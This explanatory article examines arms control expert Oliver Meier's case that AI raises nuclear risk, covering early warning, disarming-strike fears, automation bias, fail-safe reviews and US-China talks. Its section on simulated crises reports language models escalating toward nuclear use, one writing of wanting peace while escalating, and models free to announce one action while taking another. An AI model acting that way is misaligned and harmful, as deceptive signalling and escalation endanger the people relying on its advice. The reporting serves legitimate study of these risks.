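# Oliver Meier on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risk

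## Who Oliver Meier is and what he has written on AI

Oliver Meier is a German political scientist and arms control specialist who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely. He thinks trying to hold back AI in general is hopeless, but he wants governments to slow its introduction into nuclear forces. He does not expect AI companies to help. He heads the programme on nuclear and multilateral disarmament at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London think tank on European security.

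Meier worked on treaties for more than twenty years before turning to AI. The European Leadership Network (ELN) profile *Oliver Meier* lists his fields as the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, Iran's nuclear programme and European security, but not AI. According to the Arms Control Association's older biography, he worked from 1999 to 2002 at VERTIC, a London centre that studies how to check whether states keep their agreements. He later joined the staff of Uta Zapf, who chaired the German parliament's subcommittee on disarmament. Between 2005 and 2013 he was the international representative of the Arms Control Association, an American group, and a researcher at IFSH, the peace research institute at the University of Hamburg. He was also deputy head of the international security division at SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament. After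 a second spell at IFSH he moved to the ELN, where he was Policy and Research Director before taking his present post.

During that second spell he worked close to research on military AI but was not part of it. In 2019 the German Foreign Office began funding an IFSH project on arms control and new technologies with almost four million euros. IFSH's *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und Neue Technologien* (2021) calls it the largest arms control research project that Germany has ever funded. The project hired Meier to extend its work to chemical weapons. A colleague, Christian Alwardt, did the work on AI, starting with how armed forces use the growing amount of data from their sensors.

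Meier's approach to AI reflects his background in treaties. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons forbid any toxic or biological agent that does not serve a peaceful purpose, so a poison designed with AI is illegal from the start. No comparable ban binds the states that already have nuclear weapons, so for them Meier has to look to restraint, reassurance and talks.

### Warning, decision and the fear of a first strike

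Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, communication links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Meier uses the term NC3I, which adds "information".

Suppose that Russia fires a long-range missile at the United States, or the reverse. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines within a minute or so, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Officers at a warning centre compare the signals and judge whether the attack is real. If they believe it is, they bring the head of state and senior commanders into a conference and set out the options. The leader's order then goes to the missile crews with codes that prove where it came from. The missile's flight lasts about thirty minutes, though one fired from a submarine close to the coast may take less than fifteen. Detection,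 assessment and passing on the order take up part of that time, which leaves the leader perhaps ten minutes to decide, and in bad cases only a few.

Time pressure is greatest for a state that plans to fire before incoming missiles land, a policy known as launch on warning. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, explains that such a state wants to use its launchers before the attack destroys them. A state whose missiles are at sea does not have to fire so quickly.

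False alarms are the obvious danger. In 1983 a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty saw a warning of several incoming missiles, thought it looked wrong, and disregarded it. Had he reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and order a launch, though they would have had very little time to find the mistake. Literary Hub's *What the Rise of AI-Powered Weapons Reveals About the State of Modern Warfare* therefore overstates his role when it credits him with averting nuclear war single-handedly.

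Nuclear war can start even when all the sensors work. For example, two states might each have fifty missiles, all in silos whose positions the other side knows. Each missile carries three warheads, so twenty missiles could destroy nearly all of the opponent's fifty. An attack meant to destroy nuclear forces before their owner can use them is called a disarming strike. Neither government wants a war, but in a crisis each can work out that the side that fires first keeps thirty missiles and faces almost none, while the side that waits may have none left. Each also knows that the other has worked this out, so one may fire only because it thinks the other is about to.

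Crisis stability is the absence of that pressure, when neither side in a confrontation would gain by using nuclear weapons first. If both states in the example moved half their missiles to submarines that nobody could find, they would regain most of this stability. Strategic stability is a broader condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Both depend on what governments believe as well as on what their weapons can do. If one state suspects that the other's new software can find its submarines, it will again fear a first strike, whether or not the software works.

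AI is one of several technologies that could disturb this balance. Officials call them "emerging and disruptive technologies", a loose term that usually also covers cyber operations, space weapons, quantum technology and hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

Diplomats deal with much of this under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They commit to pursuing disarmament, and the other members commit to not acquiring nuclear weapons. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty, so an agreement among the P5 would not cover them.

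### The ELN and its technology programme

The ELN brings former ministers, commanders and officials together with researchers. It holds no formal policy positions as an institution, and says so beneath its publications. Meier's essays therefore represent only his own views, and a colleague's study is not evidence of what he thinks.

The European Leadership Network (ELN) began its work on new technologies in 2020, and AI was not the main focus. Its paper *Nuclear and New Technologies* describes a project to study how nuclear decisions are affected when many technologies change at the same time. Previous work had mostly examined them one by one. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reviewed 75 English-language sources on the question. The ELN and a forecasting firm, the Oracle Partnership, then presented a worst-case scenario to twenty people who had once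 held senior nuclear posts, including former NATO secretaries general. The group expected less time for decisions, more uncertainty and some new opportunities. It also thought that decision-makers understood the technologies poorly, and it strongly wished to keep a human in the loop. These judgements about an imagined crisis help show what practitioners fear, but they cannot measure how likely any of it is.

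AI became more prominent in the ELN's work over the next few years. In November 2023 Alice Saltini, then at the ELN, published a study of how the P5 see AI in NC3. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites it alongside the main books and reports on the subject. Saltini (2025) followed her study with an EU-funded brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, urging the European Union to lead international talks on these risks, bring AI into discussions under the NPT, and commission research into the most dangerous applications. In February 2026 Ganna Pogrebna and the ELN's Rishi Paul reported on how human bias and machine bias can reinforce each other. In July Nikita Gryazin, an ELN policy fellow, wrote about crisis management in the ELN's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) and referred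 readers to Meier for the debate about governing AI.

The programme is now called *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies*. The ELN describes the programme's concerns as how people and machines work together, weaknesses in the systems, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Meier runs a different programme, and the ELN's publications on AI in nuclear decision-making have come mainly from others, including Paul, Gryazin and Saltini, who has since left the organisation.

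### The Berlin conferences

Meier wrote his main text on AI for a German government conference. Germany has been trying for a decade to bring new weapons technology into arms control. Foreign ministers Frank-Walter Steinmeier and Heiko Maas launched initiatives in 2016 and 2018, but the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP 2019) thought they needed to catch up because German thinking still focused on the Cold War, when one could count tanks and missiles. Modern forces draw their strength from the network that connects their weapons, which is much harder to count.

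The German Federal Foreign Office's conference series is called "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control". In March 2021 the ministry and the ELN also held a closed workshop under the "Rethinking Arms Control" name to open the ELN's technology project. The third conference in the series, on AI and weapons of mass destruction, took place in Berlin on 28 June 2024. The ministry's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024) puts attendance at 190 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and diplomacy. Fernando Arias, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, gave the opening speech with Günter Sautter, the German commissioner for disarmament. The ministry admitted that the debate was at an early stage.

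Anja Dahlmann of IFSH chaired a separate discussion on nuclear weapons, and Saltini was among the speakers. According to IFSH, Dahlmann concluded that AI can support military decisions and help verify disarmament, but can also speed up warfare and leave people less able to step in when something goes wrong. She added that states had made political declarations on responsible use, but that these needed more work.

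Meier ended his essay for the event by praising Germany's "pioneering role" and the conferences. Readers may discount that praise a little, because the ministry hosted the event, had paid for the IFSH project that employed him, and helps fund the ELN's technology work. This doubt applies less to the rest of the essay, because most of its demands are directed at nuclear-armed states, and Germany is not one.

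### Meier's own writing on AI

Only two of Meier's publications are about AI, and together they total roughly 3,000 words. In his larger body of work on arms control, he mentions AI only in occasional sentences.

Meier was already worried about new technology in 2013. In *Gibt es einen Formwandel der Rüstungskontrolle?* (Meier, 2013), he asked whether arms control was in crisis and mentioned missile defence and information technology along with Iran and North Korea. He also co-wrote *Rüstungskontrolle für die nächste Bundesregierung* (Fichtlscherer, Fuhrhop and colleagues, 2021), an IFSH report for the next German government with chapters on cyber security and fully autonomous weapons.

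Most of his passing references to AI are in papers on China that he wrote with Michael Staack, a political scientist at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. The first was a long study, *China's role in multilateral arms control*, published in June 2022. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022), published that December in the American journal Arms Control Today, has one sentence on AI. They explained that China prefers binding treaties between governments that limit particular objects, while Western states want rules of behaviour that also involve companies and civil society. The two camps divide over military AI in the same way as over weapons in space. Meier and Staack also wrote that China is unlikely to discuss limits on hypersonic missiles because it believes it is ahead. The same reasoning would apply to any state that thinks it leads in AI.

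In February 2024, Meier and Staack followed with a short briefing for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. They noted Germany's interest in reducing risks from the interaction of emerging technologies and nuclear weapons, but mentioned AI only as a topic for American and Chinese experts. An eight-page successor, *Focused Multilateralism*, appeared in March 2025 and drew on two week-long visits to Beijing. It does not mention AI, but it includes a proposal on the safety of nuclear arsenals that matters for Meier's case.

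The first of Meier's two texts on AI itself, *The fast and the deadly* (2024), is about 1,900 words long. The European Leadership Network (ELN) published it on 27 June 2024, the day before the Berlin conference. It covers all weapons of mass destruction, so only part of it deals with the danger of nuclear use. The second, *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), is about 1,150 words long, and the ELN published it on 8 June 2026. It was prompted by a Vatican event on 25 May at which Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, responded to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Despite its title, the article is about the conduct of AI companies and has only one sentence on the present risk of nuclear war.

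Much of his other work published in 2026 is on subjects other than AI. He wrote pieces on the lessons of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on Israel's attacks on Iran's nuclear programme for the ELN's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026), a May collection timed for the NPT review conference. Bailey Schiff and Diya Ashtakala wrote its piece on emerging technologies. *AI, Space, Nuclear Risks and Arms Control*, a volume of papers from a German-Chinese conference edited by Hegewisch (2026), appeared a month later. Tobias Fella and Lucian Bumeder wrote its chapter on AI and nuclear weapons, while Meier wrote one on protecting nuclear power plants in wartime.

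## How Meier says AI raises the risk of nuclear use

In "The fast and the deadly", an essay that the European Leadership Network published in June 2024, Meier sorts the risks of AI into three levels. He says AI speeds up work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, makes them easier to acquire for people who now lack the knowledge, and lowers the threshold for using them. Nuclear use worries him most. He also sees benefits. AI can search huge amounts of data for unusual patterns, which would help inspectors check whether states keep their arms control agreements, and it could give leaders a better picture of events in a crisis. Meier complains that these uses get too little attention while military work moves ahead quickly.

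He deals with the first two levels briefly. He says AI could make uranium enrichment more efficient, and he doubts that the limits which stop commercial chatbots from explaining how to build such weapons will hold. He also cites a chemistry experiment in which an AI model, running on ordinary hardware, took under six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Meier credits "Filippa Lentzos and colleagues", but Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins ran the experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug discovery company. Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, co-authored the 2022 paper about it, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, with Urbina as first author. Urbina and Ekins changed a model that normally penalises toxicity to reward it instead. The output included the known nerve agent VX. Nobody made the new molecules,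 so their toxicity is only a prediction.

### From faster analysis to the fear of a disarming strike

Meier gives the path to nuclear use only a few sentences, so several of its steps need filling in.

Meier begins with early warning, where he accepts that AI can help. Satellites and radars produce more data than people can read in a few minutes, and software can merge the signals and compare them with records of earlier launches. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the system could also use intelligence on whether an opponent has raised the readiness of its forces or changed its submarine patrols.

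The same ability is useful for planning an attack. According to Long, machine learning already does much of the initial sorting of satellite images at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and much American nuclear and conventional targeting relies on those images. Software that can detect a missile launch may also learn to find missiles on trucks, and putting missiles on trucks is one of the main ways of keeping them safe. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), Jon Wolfsthal describes an old Russian fear, now shared by China, of a "splendid strike" in which the United States would destroy most of an opponent's nuclear weapons and use missile defences against the few that survived. Mobile launchers have been a key obstacle to such a strike, and Wolfsthal thinks AI would make the United States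 look more capable of overcoming it.

Because of secrecy, a government cannot easily tell whether its opponent has improved its early warning or its targeting. The opponent will not explain, because revealing how well its software finds launchers would also reveal how to hide from it. Participants at the federation's 2025 workshop expected states to assume the worst, for instance that a rival had set its early warning system to trigger a launch automatically.

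There is good evidence that governments and their advisers have this fear. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite researchers at Tsinghua University who wrote that China and Russia increasingly worry about technology for tracking mobile launchers. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued for putting American missiles on trucks, because AI and better sensors might one day expose the submarines. None of this proves that anyone can find the launchers or the submarines, but Meier's argument requires only that governments suspect they can be found.

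Whether the fear is justified depends on the size of the arsenal. In a paper on the nuclear effects of conventional military AI, SIPRI (2025) expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly safe in the near term and smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to become more vulnerable. AI may also help states hide their weapons. Some experts at the 2025 workshop thought China could use it to track American search systems and move its launchers out of their way.

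The last step in Meier's argument is the weakest. He writes that fear of a disarming strike sets up "a race to the bottom in nuclear decision-making". He does not explain the phrase, but he presumably means that each side moves towards launch on warning. However, a state that fears such a strike can instead dig more silos or make more of its missiles mobile. These measures cost money and may start an arms race, but they do not shorten the time anyone has to decide. Su and colleagues list these responses alongside launch on warning. They also found that nobody has yet directly linked AI to any state's move towards launch on warning, although many nuclear-armed states have looked at using AI for early warning.

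Meier's last step looks most plausible in South Asia. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The short distance and the missile's speed caused this time pressure, which would have existed without AI. But as Su and colleagues point out, Pakistan now has a strong reason to buy AI that speeds up its response.

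### Bad data, misplaced trust and military training

Meier also worries that an AI system may work from data that are incomplete or that an enemy has manipulated, a risk that would exist even if nobody were planning a first strike. He calls such problems structural and supports this with a United Nations study of how gender bias enters machine learning, a subject only distantly related to missile warning. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, gives a better argument. There have been very few nuclear crises, so developers would have to train their systems partly on invented ones. A detection system can still learn from records of many real missile launches, but a system that tells a president what the other side intends has almost no comparable data. SIPRI similarly says that AI may predict very well where a missile will land but still fail to predict what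 a government will do.

Another worry is automation bias. The Soviet officer who disbelieved his screen in 1983 is the standard example of someone who resisted it. Small design choices can make it harder to resist. Wolfsthal asks readers to compare a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", when both could be based on the same satellite image. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the problem starts well before the launch decision, because AI used throughout the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

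Saltini's project tested some of this in two tabletop exercises with experts from all the P5 states. Participants had to handle a crisis while believing that an opponent had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Younger participants tended to trust the AI's output, but many participants went back to traditional systems for warning and data analysis. Participants were also more willing to believe the AI when its output matched their own views. These workshop exercises prove little about real commanders, but the last result suggests a danger besides blind obedience to machines. A leader who already leans towards attack could treat matching AI output as an independent second opinion.

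### A false-alarm calculation

Over-reliance can be dangerous even when the machine is very good. A simple calculation, which uses invented numbers and is not Meier's own, shows why.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack in any given year is 1 in 1,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and it also gives one false alarm a year on average. Over 1,000 years one would expect about one attack, which the system would almost certainly catch, and 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

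0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold, to one every ten years, and detects attacks as well as before. There are now 100 false alarms in 1,000 years, and the chance that an alarm is real becomes

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

This is a large improvement, yet 99 alarms in 100 are still false. Officers used to see a false alarm every year and learned to doubt the system. Their successors may serve for years without seeing one, so they may well believe an alarm when it comes.

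Whether the country is safer depends on how much that trust grows. If staff believed one in every 100 false alarms and the old system produced one a year, they would be fooled about once a century. With the new system's one false alarm a decade, they would be fooled equally often if they believed one in ten. The AI therefore makes the country safer if trust grows less than tenfold, and more dangerous if it grows more. The experts who met in 2025 knew of no agreed American method for weighing such trade-offs.

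An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of attack in one tense week is 1 in 100, an alarm from the old system has about a one in three chance of being real, and an alarm from the new system has a more than four in five chance. Better warning is worth much more in that week, but if the new system gives a false alarm then, people will have good reason to believe it.

### How much AI there is in nuclear command

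Meier states as fact that "all nuclear weapon states have begun to integrate AI" into their command systems. The strength of the evidence for this depends heavily on what counts as AI.

Saltini reached nearly the same conclusion about the P5 seven months before Meier. She thanks him for his guidance in her acknowledgements, so the two claims are not fully independent. Most of the AI she found already in place is an old kind that follows rules written by programmers. The United States and the Soviet Union used such programs during the Cold War to plan launches and guide missiles. Mishra and Reiner, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, likewise say that automation and AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. If rule-based software counts as AI, Meier is probably right about the P5, but then the integration began long before the technology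 that now alarms people.

The evidence for machine learning is thinner. Saltini's main table lists, for each of the P5, what official papers and independent experts say AI could do in areas such as early warning, targeting and communications. The table mostly records interest in these uses, and every entry for Russia comes from independent experts. The VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024) describes a Vienna panel where Héloïse Fayet of the French institute IFRI said that French officials thought the technology too immature to judge its effect on nuclear decisions. She also said that researchers in France agreed the country should keep AI out of NC3. If France has followed that advice, Meier's "all" is wrong for modern AI.

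The United States is the best documented case. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that American forces use older, rule-based AI to combine early warning data from several command centres, and that they were probably exploring machine learning. It could not establish whether they were considering generative AI, the kind used in chatbots. Much of the American system was too old to run modern AI. A larger group of more than sixty people met in February 2026 and again assumed that parts of NC3 contain AI, though their report does not name any new system.

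There is less public evidence about the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Su and colleagues. Meier may mean only the P5, since "nuclear-weapon states" is the NPT's term for them. If he means all nine, public evidence does not support his claim. SIPRI (2026) finds that the risks of miscalculation and escalation are growing while states rely more on nuclear weapons, but that could be true with or without AI, so it does not settle whether he is right.

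### Language models in simulated crises

Finally, Meier worries that systems designed and trained for military use will be biased towards fighting a war rather than avoiding one. He offers no evidence for this. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the part of governments.

Saltini describes one of these in her 2025 brief, which the European Leadership Network republished. Researchers gave five models control of countries in a simulation, and the models tended to escalate. One moved towards nuclear war while writing "I just want to have peace in the world". Saltini cautions that the researchers tested the models without modifying them, and that developers could probably train them to behave differently.

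Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear-armed states through a crisis, choosing each turn from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another, and they wrote out their reasoning as they went. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which supports Meier's concern about shrinking decision times.

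The study provides limited evidence about real NC3 because its models had full authority over their countries, and no government is known to have given a model such authority. Payne did not run the same games with human teams, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and a model that treats the crisis as a game to be won may behave differently when told that the missiles are real. The study also does not directly test Meier's claim, because it used general commercial models and he was writing about systems trained for war. But its results suggest that the problem may appear even in models without military training. This matters if officers start asking such models for advice, even if the officers still make every decision themselves.

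### The sceptics' case

Many specialists think the public is worried about the wrong thing, because no government will let a machine decide to launch. The speakers on the Vienna panel, who covered Britain, China, France and Russia, all agreed that full automation was inconceivable for the P5. One reason for doubt is that the Soviet Union built Perimetr, a partly automatic system that could enable a launch without further orders from the leadership once certain conditions were met. Long thinks a ruler who trusts neither the generals nor any successor might be tempted by an AI version. But he treats this as an extreme case, and both China and the United States have rejected the idea.

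This objection largely does not apply to Meier, because he does not predict that a machine will launch nuclear weapons. He welcomes the agreement that a human must stay in the loop, but worries about what that human will see and believe.

Long's second argument does address Meier's points about faulty data and over-reliance. American early warning is already highly automated and can already produce false alarms. Long thinks adding AI would increase that risk only modestly and could speed up the assessment of a possible attack, which might give a president more minutes to decide. He is probably right about the technology for detecting missiles, but he gives no figures and compares the new system with the current one without considering how much staff would trust the new one. The extra minutes are also uncertain. Some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that quick analysis would push leaders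 to decide more quickly, and a panellist at the 2026 meeting argued that delay is useful because it gives diplomats time to talk.

Long's argument is also about a state's own warning system, and it does not reduce the fear of a disarming strike, which does not depend on machines making mistakes. If AI became reliable enough to find every mobile launcher, bad data would be less of a concern for Meier, but the launchers' owner would have even more reason to fire them early.

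## What Meier asks of nuclear-armed states

Meier wrote in his 2024 essay for the European Leadership Network that trying to slow the development of AI would be "a fool's errand". But he thinks governments can slow its integration with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, from research and production to planning for their use. The distinction makes some sense, because a company can train a new model without asking any government, whereas the armed forces must buy, test and connect the model before a missile warning centre can use it.

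Meier also says it "must" be possible to stop AI from spilling over from conventional forces into nuclear ones, but he gives no argument for this. *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, an ELN report (Bianco and Paul, 2024), uses NC3 as a general term that includes tactical as well as strategic systems. Under that definition, an air force that buys AI to combine its radar tracks may have put it into NC3 without anyone making a decision about nuclear weapons. The line between conventional and nuclear uses is hardest to draw for sensors and intelligence. American satellite images serve both conventional and nuclear targeting, and software that finds supply trucks can probably be trained to find missile trucks. The line is clearer closer to launch. The codes that authenticate a launch order have no conventional use, and a government can choose not to install AI in the systems that handle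 them.

Bianco and Paul recommend that states define exactly what each new technology is for and use it only for that purpose. Someone would then have to formally approve any spillover into other uses, which is probably the most Meier can hope for.

### Fail-safe reviews

Meier's most concrete request is for fail-safe reviews, in which each nuclear-weapon state would check that it can keep control of its weapons at all times, even after adding AI. He presents them as a way to carry out a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which refers to "appropriate safeguards" against failures. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, had already proposed such reviews to all nuclear-armed states in March 2020, and the European Leadership Network has campaigned for them since then with Nunn's Nuclear Threat Initiative and two other groups.

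The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering. *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network (ELN) (Berghofer, 2025), traces an early use of it in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific further order, so a radio failure would stop the attack. Reviewers apply the same test to the whole system, looking for any fault, intrusion or false report that could lead to a nuclear launch. Gryazin, also writing for the ELN, says that where AI is involved they should also check whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether it is still clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt an automated process.

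As far as outsiders know, only the United States has conducted comprehensive reviews of this kind. An independent commission carried out the first between 1990 and 1992. It had to look for ways to prevent unauthorised use and make sure that authorised orders would get through on time. Little about its results is public, but Berghofer links them to the coded control devices the US Navy later added to its Trident missiles. New threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare led Congress to order the second review in the defence authorisation act for 2022, which became law in December 2021. Both times the reviewers had access to secrets but did not belong to the nuclear establishment.

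The second review ended in 2024. According to the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Fail-Safe Review*, publication was expected that summer. By October 2025 the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review, and Berghofer assumed that even Congress had not yet heard the results.

In July 2024, a month after Meier's essay, the European Leadership Network published its own checklist, *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*, with money from the German Foreign Office. Bianco and Paul wrote its "guardrails", which are recommended practices and public pledges, for the United States, Britain and France. States that are less willing to adopt these can answer a list of questions in private. One question is "Are military personnel adequately trained to recognise signals of a potential system breach?" Another is whether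 the state has "measurable indicators" of overreliance on new technology in NC3.

The question about overreliance is the more useful of the two. In the false-alarm calculation above, AI made a country safer only if false alarms fell by a larger factor than operators' trust grew. A state could measure that trust by giving its crews simulated false alarms and counting how many they believe. Many of the other questions begin with "how comprehensively" or "how effectively" but set no standard, so an official can simply answer "very".

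Berghofer accepts that French and British safeguards are strong, and she asks both governments to say more about them rather than conduct a new audit. French law already describes a system of government control that separates the people who secure the weapons from those who would carry out an order, and the government reports on it to parliament. Britain has no single document of this kind. A secretive Ministry of Defence group appears to monitor the weaknesses of the British deterrent, and Berghofer found only one recent exchange on the subject in Parliament. Lord Browne prompted it in March 2023, a month after signing the fail-safe campaign's public appeal.

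She proposed that each country describe its safeguards in a paper for the 2026 NPT conference, or that they write one together. She also wanted Britain, which became chair of the P5 in September 2025, to start a discussion within the group. The group would first need a glossary, because "fail-safe" is hard to translate into Chinese or Russian, and French officials tend to avoid the term.

One objection is that a secret self-audit doesn't reassure people who cannot read it. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* gives the campaign's answer, which is that states can act at once, without "any negotiation, treaty, or verification". This is a good answer where the danger is an accident. If Russia finds and fixes a fault that could have turned a false alarm into a launch, Americans are safer even if they never hear about it.

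A secret review will not reassure an opponent who fears a disarming strike, and might even increase that fear. The first American review was also meant to ensure that authorised launches would work, so a nervous rival could mistake a new one for preparation for a strike.

Outsiders can see whether a government has ordered a review, who led it and whether parliament received a briefing, but not whether anyone fixed the faults. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, goes further in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check that they follow best practice.

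### A pledge to leave the opponent's command system alone

Meier also suggests that the nuclear-weapon states pledge not to use AI to interfere with their adversaries' NC3. Each state could make this pledge alone, in a single sentence. Bianco and Paul explain that such interference is dangerous because it can create false warnings or cut leaders off from their forces, and a government that fears losing control of its weapons may decide to fire them first.

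The pledge would be easy to make, but it would require a state to give up cyber operations that its planners may value, and no outsider could confirm that it had done so. An intruder who is only spying on a warning network may look much like one preparing to disable it. Limiting the pledge to AI makes checking harder, because the victim of an attack may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote the code.

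The ELN's framework includes a simpler version of the promise, which rules out attacks on an adversary's NC3 by any means. It also includes questions about how clearly states have communicated the promise and whether they have rules to make every level of the military keep it. If a state published those rules, its rivals would at least have a standard for judging its conduct.

The definition of NC3 is a problem for this pledge too. If the term covers tactical data systems, an air force could hardly fight a conventional war without breaking the pledge. States could also disagree about whether a particular attack broke it. Kimball counts India's attack in May 2025 on the air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure by weapons with AI-enabled targeting, but India could reply that it hit an air base. A pledge by the P5 alone would not bind India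 anyway.

### Agreeing where AI must stop

Meier also wants the nuclear-weapon states to reach a better understanding among themselves of "the limits of AI integration" into their command systems. They would have to tell each other which tasks they keep free of AI. Inspectors could not verify this the way they verify missile numbers, because software cannot be counted and an engineer can change it the day after they leave.

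Rivals would have to rely on indirect signs, such as published doctrine and how forces behave in exercises. Gryazin suggests that states begin with voluntary exchanges about their principles and give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. His model is the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War under which states in Europe exchange military information and announce major manoeuvres.

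The nuclear-weapon states already agree that a human must stay in the loop before any launch. Meier welcomes this but warns that they may understand human control differently. At its weakest, human control means only that a person must approve the launch. That would allow a system in which software detects the attack and ranks the responses, and the president has two minutes to approve one. Human control could also mean that people identify the targets, as the ELN's framework recommends, or that the leader knows which parts of a briefing came from AI and has time to question them.

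The P5 are the obvious group to settle this, but they barely talk to each other. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group had hoped they would issue a joint statement on fail-safe measures around the time of the NPT review conference, which began in April 2026. Halfway through the conference, Meier and his ELN colleague Jana Baldus gave separate accounts of what was going wrong (Meier and Baldus 2026, *ELN reflections*). Baldus described all five states fiercely accusing each other of undermining the treaty or international security.

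Meier saw two deeper problems. Russia and the United States believe powerful states should have their own spheres of influence, which does not fit a treaty based on law and compromise. Washington was also using the conference to promote the Trump administration's nationalist agenda, and nobody had taken over the leading role the United States once played. Meier thought the European Union was best placed to do so, but its members were divided and afraid of antagonising Trump. The conference was the third in a row to fail.

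Meier does not mention AI in his diagnosis, but it makes his proposals less likely to be adopted. Governments that will not use the treaty to settle their disputes over nuclear testing are unlikely to use it to explain their warning software. For now, the measures most likely to be adopted are those a state can take alone.

On 16 July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, met in Rome and adopted a declaration that goes further than Meier's essay. They called for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command and launch systems, and for fail-safe reviews to protect nuclear forces from manipulation by AI. "Reckless" is a weak word for a treaty, because every government will say its own integration is careful. Gryazin thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time. Until then he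 wants states to give their leaders longer to decide, for instance by taking nuclear forces off high alert. Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

Meier's essay includes nothing of this kind, which is a surprising gap. If he fears a race towards launch on warning, the most direct remedy is to make launches slower. That would help against false alarms from either AI or an old radar.

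### Washington and Beijing

Meier thought an understanding between China and the United States on guardrails against the military misuse of AI would be "the single most important measure" for slowing the AI race. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to intensify their consultations on AI and other issues, but when Meier wrote, China was hesitating to begin them. In November 2024 the two leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Gryazin calls this "an encouraging precedent" but points out that the leaders did not define how human control should work. He thinks decision-makers must at least know when an assessment comes from AI and have the authority and time to disregard it.

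Talks under Trump have produced broader and vaguer promises. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis of the May 2026 summit, argues that the two governments mean different things by "strategic stability." It adds that their new trade board appeared not to cover AI or military technology.

Before the next summit, in Washington in September, Kimball urged the presidents to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. They agreed instead to a general dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons. Berkowitz's *U.S.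 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

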